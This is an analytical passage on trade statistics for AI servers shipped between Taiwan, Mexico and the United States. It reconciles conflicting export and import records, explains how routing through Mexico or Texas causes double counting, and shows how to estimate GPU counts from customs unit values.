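S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026) puts Mexican imports of computer servers from Taiwan at $28.4 billion in the half-year, after $15.1 billion in all of 2025.

| Flow, January–June 2026 | Value | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to the United States | $72.2 billion | "AI servers", no code named | Banamex |
| Taiwan to Mexico | $28.4 billion | "Computer servers", no code named | S&P |
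| Mexico to the United States | $60.4 billion | "Computer servers", no code named | Banamex |
| Mexico to all countries | $82.9 billion | "Computer servers", no code named | S&P |

The two Mexican export figures are hard to reconcile. The United States took 93.9% of Mexico's server exports in the year to June 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Applying that share to Mexico's server exports for the half-year gives about $78 billion, well above Banamex's $60.4 billion. Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026) reports $46.9 billion for January to May, which is consistent with Banamex's figure and would leave $13.5 billion for June. The higher figure most likely covers a wider product group, perhaps including other kinds of computer.

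Mexico's total goods imports from Taiwan were $43.9 billion in the half-year, three times as much as a year earlier, according to Bank of Mexico data in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* (2026). The article gives $46.6 billion for the last full year, which it labels as 2026, but this must be 2025. On these figures, servers rose from about a third of Mexico's goods imports from Taiwan in 2025 to almost two thirds in early 2026. Mexican factories may have started to receive more finished trays and fewer boards and chips, or importers may have changed the code they declare.

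### Checking the Banamex shares

Banamex's dollar figures and percentages imply two different totals for US server imports, and the $26 billion gap between them is too large to come from rounding. The total is $201 billion if $72.2 billion is 36% of it, but $175 billion if $60.4 billion is 34.5% of it.

The monthly trade tables from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) provide an official check on Banamex's numbers. They use the Census Bureau's "end-use" categories, which group the ten-digit codes by how buyers use the goods. Imports of "computers" were $220.8 billion from January to July 2026, including $34.6 billion in July. The first-half total was therefore $186.2 billion, which is between the two totals that Banamex's numbers imply.

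| | Banamex's share | Banamex's dollars as a share of $186.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| Mexico | 34.5% | 32.4% |
| Both | 70.5% | 71.2% |

The combined share for Taiwan and Mexico agrees well with the Census total, but the split between them does not, possibly because Banamex took its dollar figures from the exporters' records and its shares from American ones. Two sets of records can list the same machine under different countries. For example, US customs ruled that the rack from Mexico was Taiwanese for trade-remedy duties.

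The close match for the combined share also suggests that Banamex's denominator is all computers, including laptops, rather than servers alone. Other evidence supports this. Banamex says China supplied 60.4% of the same market in 2017, which is plausible if the market includes many Chinese laptops but not if it is only servers, since the Taiwanese ministry said in 2024 that Mexico had kept around 70% of US server imports. TradeInt's *What are the US top import products in Q1 2026?* puts imports under the whole computer heading, 8471, at $88.3 billion for the first quarter, roughly half of the $186.2 billion.

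Mexico and Taiwan together supplied about 70% of American computer imports, and probably a larger share of server imports. It is less certain that Mexico overtook Taiwan in the spring, because its apparent lead is only a few percentage points, and the dollar values and import shares are inconsistent by about that much.

### The latest months

US imports kept rising in July 2026, reaching $34.6 billion for computers and $26.8 billion for computer accessories, both well above June. BEA (2026) lists July as the record month for imports of all goods from Mexico, at $60.5 billion, and from Taiwan, at $25.7 billion.

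The Taiwanese record was only slightly above the $24.7 billion that Bloomberg Law's *US Imports More From Taiwan Than China for First Time in Decades* (2026) reported for December 2025. Over about the same period, American imports of computers and accessories grew by more than two thirds. *Imports of goods* (2026), from the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, gives an annual rate of $435.7 billion for computers, peripherals and parts in the last quarter of 2025, or $36.3 billion a month. The July 2026 figure for the two equivalent categories was $61.4 billion. Very little of that growth can have come directly from Taiwan, so counting only direct shipments would miss most of it.

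Computers and accessories again drove the growth in imports in September, according to IndustryWeek's *US Trade Deficit Contracts Slightly in September* (2026). The advance estimate for October put US goods imports at a record $365.3 billion, with capital goods accounting for $13.4 billion of the $21.1 billion increase, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Goods Imports Hit Record $365.3 Billion in October* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump, the trade deficit and AI*, linked the record to the administration's push for AI. However, the advance estimate gives figures only for broad groups such as capital goods, which also includes aircraft and medical equipment.

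### Counting one rack twice

The three legs must not be added together, because the same machine can appear in two of them. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes 18 compute trays worth $3.0 million and ships them to Mexico. Taiwan records an export of $3.0 million, and Mexico an import of the same amount. Workers in Mexico build the trays into a rack, which enters the United States at $3.4 million. (These prices are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic.)

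Adding the two legs gives $6.4 million of AI server trade, but there is only one rack, worth $3.4 million, with 72 GPUs. The sum counts the $3.0 million of trays twice, once on their own and once inside the rack.

A change of route can therefore look like growth. If a cloud company buys 100 such racks directly from Taiwan, the purchase adds $340 million to world trade in servers. If it buys another 100 through Mexico the next year, that purchase adds $640 million. The statistics show an increase of 88%, although the company received the same number of GPUs each year.

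Subtracting a country's exports from its imports is a way to find what stayed there. Mexico imported $3.0 million and exported $3.4 million, so its net imports are minus $0.4 million. The United States imported $3.4 million and exported nothing. Mexico's figure is negative because its exports include the value that the Mexican factory added, including the price of the network switch and other components bought under other codes. Mexico did not lose accelerators, since 72 GPUs entered the country and 72 left.

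An analyst who only wants to know what reached the United States can leave out shipments from Taiwan to Mexico and doesn't need to subtract anything for Mexico. On Banamex's figures for early 2026, the two flows into the United States were $72.2 billion and $60.4 billion, a total of $132.6 billion. Including the $28.4 billion of servers that went from Taiwan to Mexico would inflate that total by about a fifth.

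### GPUs that enter the United States twice

Leaving out the Taiwan–Mexico leg does not prevent double counting if the GPUs enter the United States first. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) describes how companies import foreign-made GPUs and components into the United States, send them to countries such as Mexico for assembly, and bring them back inside servers at a much higher value. Epoch AI gives the example of Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer that has supplied OpenAI's Stargate data centers this way.

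In a second hypothetical example, a rack's GPU boards, worth $2.0 million, fly from Taiwan to Texas and then go by truck to Mexico. The other tray components, worth $1.0 million, go directly from Taiwan to Mexico. The finished rack again enters the United States at $3.4 million.

| Millions of dollars | Trays go straight to Mexico | GPU boards pass through Texas first |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to the United States | 0 | 2.0 |
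| United States to Mexico | 0 | 2.0 |
| Taiwan to Mexico | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Mexico to the United States | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| All flows added together | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| US imports | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| US imports minus US exports | 3.4 | 3.4 |

American imports now contain the GPU boards twice. Subtracting exports removes the extra $2.0 million and gives the right answer on both routes:

net arrivals = imports from all countries − exports to all countries

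Subtracting US exports from imports works only if the calculation covers every code the hardware might travel under, including the one for loose GPUs (8542.31). If boards leave the United States as computer parts (8473.30) and come back inside a rack (8471.50), an analyst who nets each code separately will find a net loss of parts and overstate the gain in servers.

It also has to cover all exports, not just re-exports, because boards that a Texas factory makes from imported GPUs leave as domestic exports and still come back.

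Net imports also need to be measured over more than one month. Boards could arrive in March, leave in April and return in June, making monthly net imports plus $2.0 million, minus $2.0 million and plus $3.4 million. American computer exports swing sharply. The Census Bureau recorded rises of $2.6 billion for computers and $1.6 billion for accessories in January 2026, while BEA (2026) recorded falls of $2.1 billion and $2.0 billion in May. Sums over six or twelve months smooth out most of this variation.

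American exports of computers and peripherals rose from an annual rate of around $50 billion in 2023 to more than $150 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to re-exports of foreign-made goods. Imports rose to nearly $600 billion. Subtracting exports leaves net imports somewhere below $450 billion, so the gross figure overstates what stayed in the country by about a third. Some of the exports went to data centers in other countries and never came back, but they should be subtracted too, because that hardware is no longer in the United States.

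Epoch AI also found that net imports have closely tracked American investment in computing equipment, with both reaching about $400 billion a year. This match offers only limited support for subtracting exports from imports, because BEA estimates equipment investment largely by adding imports to domestic shipments and subtracting exports. The two series would therefore move together for any product that is mostly imported.

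### A gap of $16 billion

Trade data for 2025 do not match the example. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that US imports of servers and GPUs from Mexico rose by $40 billion that year, while Mexico's imports of the same goods from Taiwan rose by $24 billion. If Mexican factories only assembled Taiwanese trays into racks, and added value at the rate in the example, $24 billion of trays would become about $27 billion of racks, leaving about $13 billion of the increase in US imports unexplained.

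Mexican labor and materials can explain only a small part of the $16 billion difference between the two CSIS figures. UBS estimates that Mexican factories import more than 95% of the inputs for computers and other electronics, according to Mexico News Daily. A deputy economy minister in the state of Chihuahua thought Mexico could realistically aim for 3% to 7% local content in a server, and even 7% of $40 billion is less than $3 billion.

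Other goods from Taiwan explain somewhat more. Mexican factories also buy Taiwanese circuit boards, chips and power equipment, which the CSIS definition of servers and GPUs may exclude. Mexico's imports of all goods from Taiwan grew by 169.0% in 2025, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Given a total of $46.6 billion, that implies an increase of about $29 billion. Even if every extra dollar went into servers for the United States, which is surely an overestimate, that would add no more than $5 billion to the CSIS figure.

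Subtracting $2 billion for Mexican content and $5 billion for other Taiwanese goods leaves about $9 billion. This could be memory, cables and cooling parts from other Asian countries, or GPUs that came through the United States. Epoch AI's account makes the second explanation plausible, and the growth in American computer exports is easily large enough to cover the amount, but no published figure isolates GPUs on this route.

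The loop explains the gap only if Mexican records list those GPUs as American. An importer in Mexico who declares where the chips were made would list them as Taiwanese, even if they arrived from Texas. The $24 billion would then already include them, and the missing $9 billion would have to come from somewhere else.

Stockpiles are a less likely explanation. Mexican factories could have assembled racks in 2025 from trays they imported in 2024, but when production grows this fast, factories normally end the year with more parts than they started with. That raises imports relative to exports, which makes the discrepancy harder to explain.

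The gap seems to have persisted in 2026. In the first half of the year, Mexico exported $82.9 billion of servers, by S&P's figures, and imported $43.9 billion of goods of all kinds from Taiwan. At least $39 billion of the export value must therefore have come from other sources. Banamex's lower figure of $60.4 billion for exports to the United States reduces the difference to $16.5 billion. With either figure, imports from Taiwan are a poor measure of how many GPUs pass through Mexico, and the $3.4 million in the worked example is safer to count than the $3.0 million.

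### Shipments that moved to avoid tariffs

Companies that expect a tariff have a reason to import early, which shifts hardware into an earlier month's trade figures. Taiwan's exports to Mexico were $2.7 billion in January 2025, the month President Trump took office, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan’s Exports to Mexico Soar 480% in January* (2025). Graphics cards were the main product. The Taiwanese finance ministry's head of statistics attributed January's strong exports both to demand for AI and to companies stocking up before a trade war.

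Early buying was probably not the main cause, because server imports did not drop once the rush was over. American goods imports as a whole did, falling from $342 billion in March 2025 to $277 billion in April, the month in which Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries. Between the same two months, imports from Taiwan under the three server codes rose from $6.3 billion to $8.6 billion, and they kept rising until July. The broader FRED series for computers and parts grew in every quarter of 2025.

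The only sign of early buying is in the detailed figures. US imports from Taiwan under 8471.80, the code for other computer units, nearly doubled to $3.0 billion in April and then fell to $0.9 billion in May. Even this may not reflect early buying, because some importers may have started declaring the same hardware under 8471.50, where imports almost tripled in May. Demand for AI servers grew so fast in 2025 that it offset any later drop in imports caused by early purchases. The annual total for 2025 therefore needs little correction, but the figure for a single month could be badly misleading.

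The tariff announced on April 2 was up to 32% for servers from Taiwan, while Mexican servers that met USMCA terms entered duty-free. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, expected Mexico to gain share and assembly in the United States to shrink, because an American factory would have to pay the tariff on its Taiwanese components. Of Taiwan's four largest contract manufacturers, only Quanta had no factory in Mexico.

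This advantage was much smaller in practice. On April 11 the White House exempted computers and their parts, including all three server codes, from the reciprocal tariffs, so racks could again enter from Taiwan without that duty. US imports from Taiwan under the three codes then exceeded $10 billion in each of May, June and July, the highest monthly totals so far for the direct route.

Mexico's shipments nevertheless kept growing, and the USMCA probably helped by protecting buyers against future tariffs. Computers qualify easily under the agreement's origin rules. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico’s soaring tech exports have taken the lead over the automotive sector* cites a Banamex economist who put Mexico's 2025 exports of "computer processors" at $80.5 billion, with only 0.71% of the value subject to a 25% tariff. The term is most likely a translation of the customs phrase "processing units"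 (code 8471.50), since Mexico does not make processor chips on anywhere near that scale.

When Mexico raised tariffs in January 2026, it left out information technology, including the servers and components it imports from Taiwan. The increase covered more than 1,400 products from countries that have no free trade agreement with Mexico, Taiwan among them. Chips, servers, graphics cards and circuit boards are about 70% of what Taiwan sells to Mexico, so Taiwanese officials expected little effect, according to Focus Taiwan.

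Each exemption applies to specific product codes, so an importer who can justify either 8471.80 or a code outside the exempt list will choose 8471.80. Such choices could explain some of the growth under the three server codes after April 2025, but they can hardly explain more than a small part of it, because the flow doubled.

### What factories in Texas do to the figures

New American factories reduce the import value recorded for each GPU, and they reduce it more when they take over more of the work. In the worked example, an American data center receives a rack of 72 GPUs in every case. If the rack comes from Mexico, it adds $3.4 million to US imports. If a plant in Texas builds the rack from 18 trays imported from Taiwan, imports are $3.0 million. If the plant imports only the chips and makes the boards and trays too, imports might be $2.2 million.

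| Stage of work done in Texas | Imported article | Likely code | Assumed import value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Complete rack | 8471.50 | $3.4 million |
| Rack assembly | Compute trays | 8471.50 | $3.0 million |
| Boards, trays and rack | GPUs and other chips | 8542.31 and other chip codes | $2.2 million |

An analyst who divided the value of server imports by $3.4 million would count 12% too few racks in the second case and none in the third. Subtracting exports would not correct the count, because the missing value never crossed the border. Keeping chips in the total and using a price that fits the imported product would correct it.

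Moving rack assembly from Mexico to Texas also changes the country totals. Imports from Mexico fall by $3.4 million per rack, and imports from Taiwan rise by $3.0 million because the trays now ship directly from Taiwan to the United States. Mexico would seem to lose a large business and Taiwan to gain one, although the factory in Taiwan ships the same trays as before.

American and Mexican factories may also work on the same machine. If Wistron sends some of the boards it makes in Fort Worth to a Mexican plant that builds the racks, each GPU on them enters the United States as a chip, leaves on a board and returns in a rack. More production in Texas would then increase both American imports and exports. This is plausible for the next few years because manufacturers are expanding in both places. In August 2026, Inventec, another Taiwanese manufacturer, announced a $450 million investment in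 Ciudad Juárez, across the border from El Paso, and Foxconn is building one of the world's largest AI server factories near Guadalajara.

If American board factories were already replacing imported servers on a large scale, imports of chips and parts should be growing faster than imports of finished computers. BEA's end-use figures show the reverse for most of 2026:

| US imports, billions of dollars | January–July 2025 | January–July 2026 | Growth |
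|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 109.9 | 220.8 | 101% |
| Computer accessories | 80.0 | 133.3 | 67% |
| Semiconductors | 43.8 | 75.0 | 71% |

In July, however, imports of accessories rose by a third from June, and imports of computers by a quarter. Wistron opened its plant that month, but the loose GPUs it needs would be recorded mainly as semiconductors, which rose by only 10%. Higher memory prices could also have raised the value of accessories. So as of July, most accelerators for American data centers still seem to have entered the country inside finished machines.

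## Where the exporter's and importer's records disagree

When a Taiwanese factory sells a server to an American company, officials in both countries record the sale, and the two figures should match. Statisticians call these paired records mirror statistics. The gap between them gives a rough idea of how much error a trade figure contains. For AI hardware sent from Taiwan to the United States, the two countries' records usually agree on the total but differ sharply on the product codes.

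### Why correct records can differ

The simplest cause of disagreement is freight, which many countries count in imports but not in exports. It explains little of the gap for servers shipped from Taiwan to the United States, because the US customs value excludes freight.

The two countries can record the same shipment in different months because of the time it spends in transit. In December 2024, Taiwan recorded $1.97 billion of exports to the United States under 8471.50, and the United States recorded only $1.13 billion of imports. In January, the United States recorded $0.98 billion and Taiwan only $0.59 billion. Servers that left in December and arrived in January could explain almost half of the December gap. Long storage in bonded warehouses has a similar effect if one country counts goods on arrival and the other only on release. According to *貿易統計資料問題*, published by Taiwan's Customs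 Administration, Taiwan has counted these goods on arrival since 2016, as the United States does in its general imports figures.

The two sides also name partner countries differently. Importers normally list the country of origin, while exporters list the last known destination. UN Comtrade warns that import records by origin cannot exactly mirror the exporter's records.

OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) describes this pattern in semiconductors. American records of exports to Mexico and Mexican records of imports from the United States differed by about $10.2 billion in 2024, because Mexico listed re-exported chips under the countries that made them. Mexico probably treated GPUs for servers the same way, so GPUs arriving through the United States are a weaker explanation for the $9 billion of missing inputs to Mexican servers in 2025.

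### The same boards under different codes

De Soyres and colleagues publish both countries' monthly records for the three server codes from January 2023 to July 2025. Adding up the months of 2024 gives these totals:

| 2024, billions of dollars | US imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's exports to the US |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 (processing units) | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 8471.80 (other units) | 6.7 | 31.8 |
| 8473.30 (parts and accessories) | 25.0 | 6.8 |
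| All three | 47.6 | 54.5 |

The American and Taiwanese totals are almost identical for processing units, the category that covers complete servers. They were also close in 2023, at $7.6 billion in American records and $7.3 billion in Taiwanese ones. *受惠人工智慧應用需求持續強勁，伺服器產值將續創佳績* (2025), from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, gives figures for server exports to the United States that also work out to $7.3 billion for 2023.

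The records for the other two codes, which cover boards, look inconsistent. Taiwan recorded nearly five times as much as the United States under 8471.80 ("other units"), and the United States recorded nearly four times as much as Taiwan under 8473.30 (parts). The monthly figures suggest that these are largely the same goods, recorded under different codes. In July 2024, American imports of parts jumped from $1.97 billion to $4.45 billion, while Taiwan's exports of other units jumped from $1.93 billion to $4.41 billion. Both then fell back. From May to December 2024, American imports of parts totaled $19.56 billion and Taiwan's exports of other units totaled $19.57 billion.

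Taiwanese exporters apparently classified most GPU boards as units of a computer, while American importers classified them as parts. The legal categories overlap enough to make both classifications defensible. Nobody has published the declarations that would prove the two series cover the same boards, but they rise and fall together and reach the same total, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

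Any tally that uses only one of the two board codes will therefore be wrong. For 2024, Taiwan's recorded exports to the United States under 8471.80 were $25 billion higher than the matching US imports, while under 8473.30 US imports were $18 billion higher than Taiwan's exports.

### The missing boards of winter 2023–24

Adding the codes together removes most of the disagreement, but not all of it.

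| Three server codes, billions of dollars | US imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's exports to the US |
|---|---|---|
| January–October 2023 | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| November 2023–April 2024 | 16.0 | 25.3 |
| May–December 2024 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| January–July 2025 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| All 31 months | 131.0 | 139.7 |

The American and Taiwanese totals for 2023 nearly match, at $24.0 billion against $23.7 billion, because discrepancies in opposite directions cancel out. American records were higher for most of the year, and Taiwanese records were much higher at the end. In December, Taiwan recorded $3.8 billion of exports and the United States recorded $1.6 billion of imports.

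From November 2023 to April 2024, the two countries' records differed by $9.3 billion, all of it in boards. Both countries still recorded just under $6 billion in complete servers. The cause of the difference is not documented, though the data rule out some explanations.

Shipping delays cannot explain why American imports are lower than Taiwanese exports. Boards delayed in transit would have been counted later, pushing American imports above Taiwanese exports, and that had not happened through July 2025. Freight charges cannot explain the gap either, because they would raise the American figure.

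Some of the boards might have entered the United States as products of another country. Taiwan's exports to the United States include re-exports, according to CEIC's *Taiwan Total Exports to USA*, so Taiwan would count a Chinese-made board that passed through Taiwan, while the United States would list it as Chinese. American imports under the three codes from everywhere except Taiwan averaged $4.8 billion a month during the gap, about $0.5 billion more than in the previous six months. That increase could explain perhaps a third of the missing amount.

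Mexico is also an unlikely destination for the missing boards. They were worth $1.5 billion a month, more than the roughly $1.2 billion a month that Mexico imported from all countries under the three codes that winter.

That leaves two guesses. American importers may have declared the boards under a code outside the three, as the US government later argued they should for one type of Nvidia board. Or Taiwanese exporters may have named the United States as the destination for boards that went to another country. Neither explains why the gap closed so abruptly in May 2024.

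### Processing units in one country, parts in the other

A different problem appears in 2025. In July the totals were close, at $12.9 billion in American records and $13.3 billion in Taiwanese ones, but the agreement on complete servers had gone. The United States put $8.9 billion under 8471.50, and Taiwan put only $3.9 billion there. The split began in May:

| May–July 2025, billions of dollars | US imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's exports to the US |
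|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 21.6 | 13.5 |
| 8471.80 | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| 8473.30 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| All three | 34.1 | 35.0 |

About $8 billion of goods that American importers declared as processing units must have left Taiwan under one of the other two codes. Compute trays are the most plausible candidate. A tray has processors and memory but operates inside a rack, so an exporter might classify it as either a unit or a part. US customs has accepted 8471.50 for a complete rack of such trays. This account of the Taiwanese exporters' reasons is a guess.

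At least one large exporter may also have changed its practice in July, when Taiwan's exports under 8473.30 rose from $1.0 billion to $4.8 billion in one month. Tariffs do not explain the split, because the April 2025 exemption covered all three codes.

Most of the sudden jump in American imports under 8471.50 in May 2025 was probably a real increase in servers and trays rather than a change in how goods were classified. American imports under the code rose by $3.9 billion that month, and Taiwan's exports under the same code rose by $2.8 billion.

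Figures for "server exports" in Taiwanese news that are based on 8471.50 were a good measure of complete servers until April 2025. Because of the split, they covered only about 62% of what American importers declared under that code over the next three months.

### The 2026 totals and the Mexican routes

The headline figures for 2026 cover all goods, so they are a less precise test. They are still informative because computers now dominate Taiwan's exports to the United States. The three server codes already made up 55% of those exports in the first two months of 2025.

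Taiwan's exports to the United States from January to October 2026 totaled about $240 billion, calculated from the shares that EconoTimes reports. Subtracting October's $32.9 billion leaves an average of $23.0 billion a month for January to September. FRED's *U.S. Imports of Goods by Customs Basis from Taiwan* (2026) shows American imports averaging $24.8 billion a month from May to September. Trade was growing, so the later months should have the higher average, and the two records are compatible. This comparison would reveal a gap as wide as that of winter 2023–24, unless an opposite gap in other goods hid it, but it would not reveal a gap of 5% or 10%.

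Comparisons of single months are still unreliable because the monthly figures fluctuate. American imports from Taiwan were $24.6 billion in May, $20.5 billion in June and $25.7 billion in July. The 16% gap between Taiwan's October exports and America's September imports of $28.4 billion doesn't measure how far the two records disagree, because they cover different months.

The best comparison for Mexico's shipments to the United States is for 2025. Opportimes (2026) reports that the United States imported $89.9 billion of computers and related units from Mexico. The Rio Times' *Mexico’s Computer Exports Surged 145% to $85 Billion in 2025* (2026) puts Mexico's computer exports to the whole world at $85.4 billion. S&P Global Market Intelligence reports that about 94% went to the United States in the year to June 2026. If the share was the same in 2025, Mexico's figure is about $80 billion,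 and the American one is 12% higher. The two product groups may not be identical, which could explain some of the difference.

Recorded US imports from Mexico exceed Mexico's own export figure, so importers evidently report most racks assembled in Mexico as Mexican. If they generally reported them as Taiwanese, the origin that US customs gave Pegatron's rack for trade-remedy duties, the US figure would be far below Mexico's. The close match between US and Taiwanese totals after April 2024 also supports this, since racks from Mexico listed as Taiwanese would have pushed the US figure above Taiwan's.

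The leg from Taiwan to Mexico is harder to check. Bank of Mexico data in Mexico News Daily imply that Mexico imported $14.6 billion of goods from Taiwan in the first half of 2025, an average of $2.4 billion a month. Taiwan recorded exports to Mexico of $2.7 billion in January, according to TrendForce. Comparing one month with a six-month average proves little, but the figures are of the same order of magnitude.

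TrendForce named graphics cards as the main product in Taiwan's January exports, while S&P names computer servers as the product leading the growth in Mexico's imports. The product mix may have changed between the two periods, or the two countries may classify the same boards and trays differently. S&P's figure of $28.4 billion for Mexican server imports from Taiwan in early 2026 reflects only one side's records, and Taiwan's total under the matching code may not match it.

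### What research on mirror data has explained

Statisticians can explain some very large gaps. In 2016, Canada recorded $48.6 billion of imports from China, while China recorded only $27.3 billion of exports to Canada. The UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019) attributes $20.7 billion of the difference to Chinese goods that reached Canada through other countries, mainly the United States. Small corrections for timing and re-exports reduced the remaining gap to $0.5 billion.

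The method works less well for individual products. For mobile phones, the same correction cut the gap from $1,967 million to $687 million, but for video game consoles it widened the gap from $304 million to $590 million. China recorded $213 million of durum wheat from Canada in a year when Canada recorded no such exports. For gaps like these, the guide recommends going back to the original declarations and contacting the companies.

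The most important step is identifying the country each shipment came through. Canada had this information for Chinese shipments, but outsiders cannot get it for American imports of AI servers because the Census Bureau does not publish imports by country of shipment. Taiwanese companies can also ask customs to keep data confidential if publishing it might reveal their business. This may also make the two countries' records differ, in a way outsiders cannot examine.

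Some gaps follow economic incentives. *Can mirror data help to capture informal international trade* examined "orphan imports", which the importing country records but the exporting country does not. A model based on factors such as distance, income and tariffs correctly predicted up to 68% of them. This is evidence that the gaps are not random, but predicting where a gap will occur does not explain its size.

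Tariffs seem to matter particularly to the disagreement between American and Chinese records. *In What Ways Has U.S. Trade with China Changed?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, found that the shortfall in recorded American imports from China grew by $25 billion in 2025. Recorded American imports from Vietnam, whose goods faced lower tariffs, appeared too high. There was much less reason to misreport Taiwanese servers, because they were exempt from the 2025 reciprocal tariffs, and the American and Taiwanese totals stayed close that summer.

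The OECD has tried to reconcile the world's trade records in a balanced dataset covering about 200 economies and more than 5,500 products. It removes freight from import values, corrects some product codes and assigns re-exports to the countries that made the goods. About 80% of countries do not report the origin of their re-exports, so the OECD infers the likely source from trade patterns. The figures are therefore partly estimates, and they end in 2024, before most of the growth in AI servers.

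### A rule for reconciling the two records

For Taiwan and the United States, a simpler rule that works reasonably well is to add up the trade each side records under the three server codes, compare the totals over many months, and report the two totals as the ends of a range.

The codes must be added together because of the boards. Combining several months removes most of the effect of shipping dates. In January 2025, American records were 38% higher than Taiwanese ones, and in February Taiwanese records were 39% higher. Over the two months combined, the gap was 6%.

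The two records can differ substantially even over a full year. From May 2023 to April 2024, Taiwan's total was about 26% higher than the American one. *Bilateral trade asymmetries*, which examines trade among 15 Asia-Pacific economies, cites a convention that counts trade data as accurate if the discrepancy is no more than 20%. The 26% gap exceeds that limit, though the gap for calendar year 2024 is within it.

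For 2024, the rule gives a range of $47.6 billion to $54.5 billion, or about $51 billion plus or minus 7%. For all 31 months, it gives $131.0 billion to $139.7 billion, or plus or minus 3%. The longer period matters more for installed stock, which builds up over several years. Part of the narrowing comes from opposite errors canceling out, so the narrower range doesn't prove greater accuracy.

The range also measures only the disagreement between the two countries' records. It leaves out uncertainty about how much of the recorded trade is AI hardware, so the value of accelerators is uncertain by more than 3% or 7%, even in a month when the two records match exactly.

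## From dollars to machines by unit value

The unit value of a trade flow is its value divided by its recorded quantity, which approximates the average price. If the United States imports 200,000 processing units worth $6 billion in a month, the unit value is $30,000. An ordinary server costs several thousand dollars and an AI server a few hundred thousand, so an average of $30,000 suggests that the flow contains some AI servers.

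A jump in unit value does not necessarily mean more AI servers. The next table starts with a hypothetical month in which about 15,070 of the 200,000 units are AI servers at $300,000 each, with eight GPUs per server, and the rest are ordinary servers at $8,000 each.

| What changes | Unit value | GPUs imported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30,000 | 120,500 |
| About 4,100 more AI servers replace ordinary ones | $36,000 | 153,400 |
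| AI servers cost $380,000 each | $36,000 | 120,500 |
| Ordinary servers cost 50% more | $33,700 | 120,500 |
| The same GPUs arrive in racks of 72, at the same price per GPU | $32,200 | 120,500 |

A more expensive generation of GPUs or higher memory prices could raise the price of an AI server to $380,000. Either would produce the same unit value as 4,100 extra AI servers, but with 33,000 fewer GPUs. An analyst therefore needs to know what customs counted as a unit and roughly what each kind of machine cost that month.

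### What customs counts as one unit

Under the U.S. Census Bureau's 2021 export schedule, American exporters report all three server codes by number, with no second unit in kilograms. Base's *Schedule B 8471.50.01.50* shows that the export line for processing units still uses number.

Imports work the same way. HSRates, a website that compiles tariff schedules, gives number as the unit for 8471.50.0150, the line for AI racks. Two of the import lines for computer parts are also counted by number, according to TariffLens' *Parts and accessories, including face plates and lock latches* (2026) and Tandom's *8473.30.51.00—Parts and accessories of the machines of heading 8471, other*.

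Customs schedules do not always record parts by number. The American export schedule lists parts of calculators and word processors in kilograms, and these share a four-digit heading with computer parts. Taiwan sets the units for its own national codes, so anyone calculating unit values from Taiwanese data should first check whether the quantity is a count or a weight.

USITC's *Fall 2025 484(f) Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2025) lists an item called "Unit of Quantity Changes for Certain Parts", which covered chapter 84, the chapter that includes computers. The changes that USITC put into force on February 1, 2026 added a count to seven lines that had used only kilograms, including parts for engines, furniture, lamps and communications satellites. Computer parts (8473.30) already had a count, so their American unit values have no break at that date.

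A count of computer parts (8473.30) is still hard to use, because a board with eight GPUs counts as one part, and so does a laptop motherboard or an empty chassis. Taiwanese exporters apparently declare most GPU boards as other computer units (8471.80), a category that should contain fewer cheap goods to pull down the average. Taiwan's unit value under 8471.80 is therefore probably more informative about GPU boards than the American one under 8473.30, provided that Taiwan reports a count.

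### A rack or 18 trays

For complete servers and racks, the recorded quantity depends on how the hardware is shipped. Suppose 72,000 GPUs enter the United States in GB300 NVL72 systems. They can arrive as 1,000 complete racks or as 18,000 compute trays with four GPUs each. U.S. Customs and Border Protection put both the tray and the rack under subheading 8471.50 in its Pegatron ruling, so the recorded quantity can differ 18-fold for the same number of GPUs.

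The unit value differs even more, because a rack contains more than its trays. At the prices assumed earlier, a rack imported whole has a unit value of $3.4 million, while its 18 trays, which cost $3.0 million together, have a unit value of about $167,000. If a company moved its rack assembly from Mexico to Texas, the number of units it imported would rise 18-fold and the unit value would fall by 95%. An analyst might conclude that cheap servers had replaced AI servers, although the company was importing as many GPUs as before.

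In a national total, ordinary servers would hide most of this change. Adding 200,000 of them at $8,000 each to the 72,000 GPUs gives a unit value of $24,900 if the GPUs come in racks and $21,100, or 15% less, if they come in trays. The distortion is worst in flows that contain little besides AI hardware, which an analyst would otherwise trust most.

A second unit of quantity would solve the problem. In February 2026 USITC added kilograms as a second unit for transformers and specified in a note that the weight includes cooling equipment but not pallets. A similar change could require importers to report the number of accelerators under 8471.50.0150. Then 1,000 racks and 18,000 trays would each appear as 72,000 accelerators, and nobody would have to infer the number from prices.

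### Separating AI servers from ordinary ones

Without such a count, an analyst can estimate the number of AI servers by assuming that a flow contains only two kinds of machine. Let V be the total value, Q the total quantity, p the price of an ordinary server and P the price of an AI server. If N of the machines are AI servers, the other Q − N are ordinary, so

V = P × N + p × (Q − N)

and solving for N gives

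N = (V − pQ) / (P − p)

The numerator is the total value minus what the machines would be worth if all of them were ordinary servers. The denominator is how much more an AI server is worth than an ordinary one.

In the hypothetical month, V is $6 billion and Q is 200,000. If all the machines were ordinary servers at $8,000 each, they would be worth $1.6 billion, which is $4.4 billion less than V. An AI server at $300,000 is worth $292,000 more than an ordinary one, so about 15,070 AI servers would account for the difference. At eight GPUs each, they contain about 120,500 GPUs. AI servers are 7.5% of the machines and about 75% of the value.

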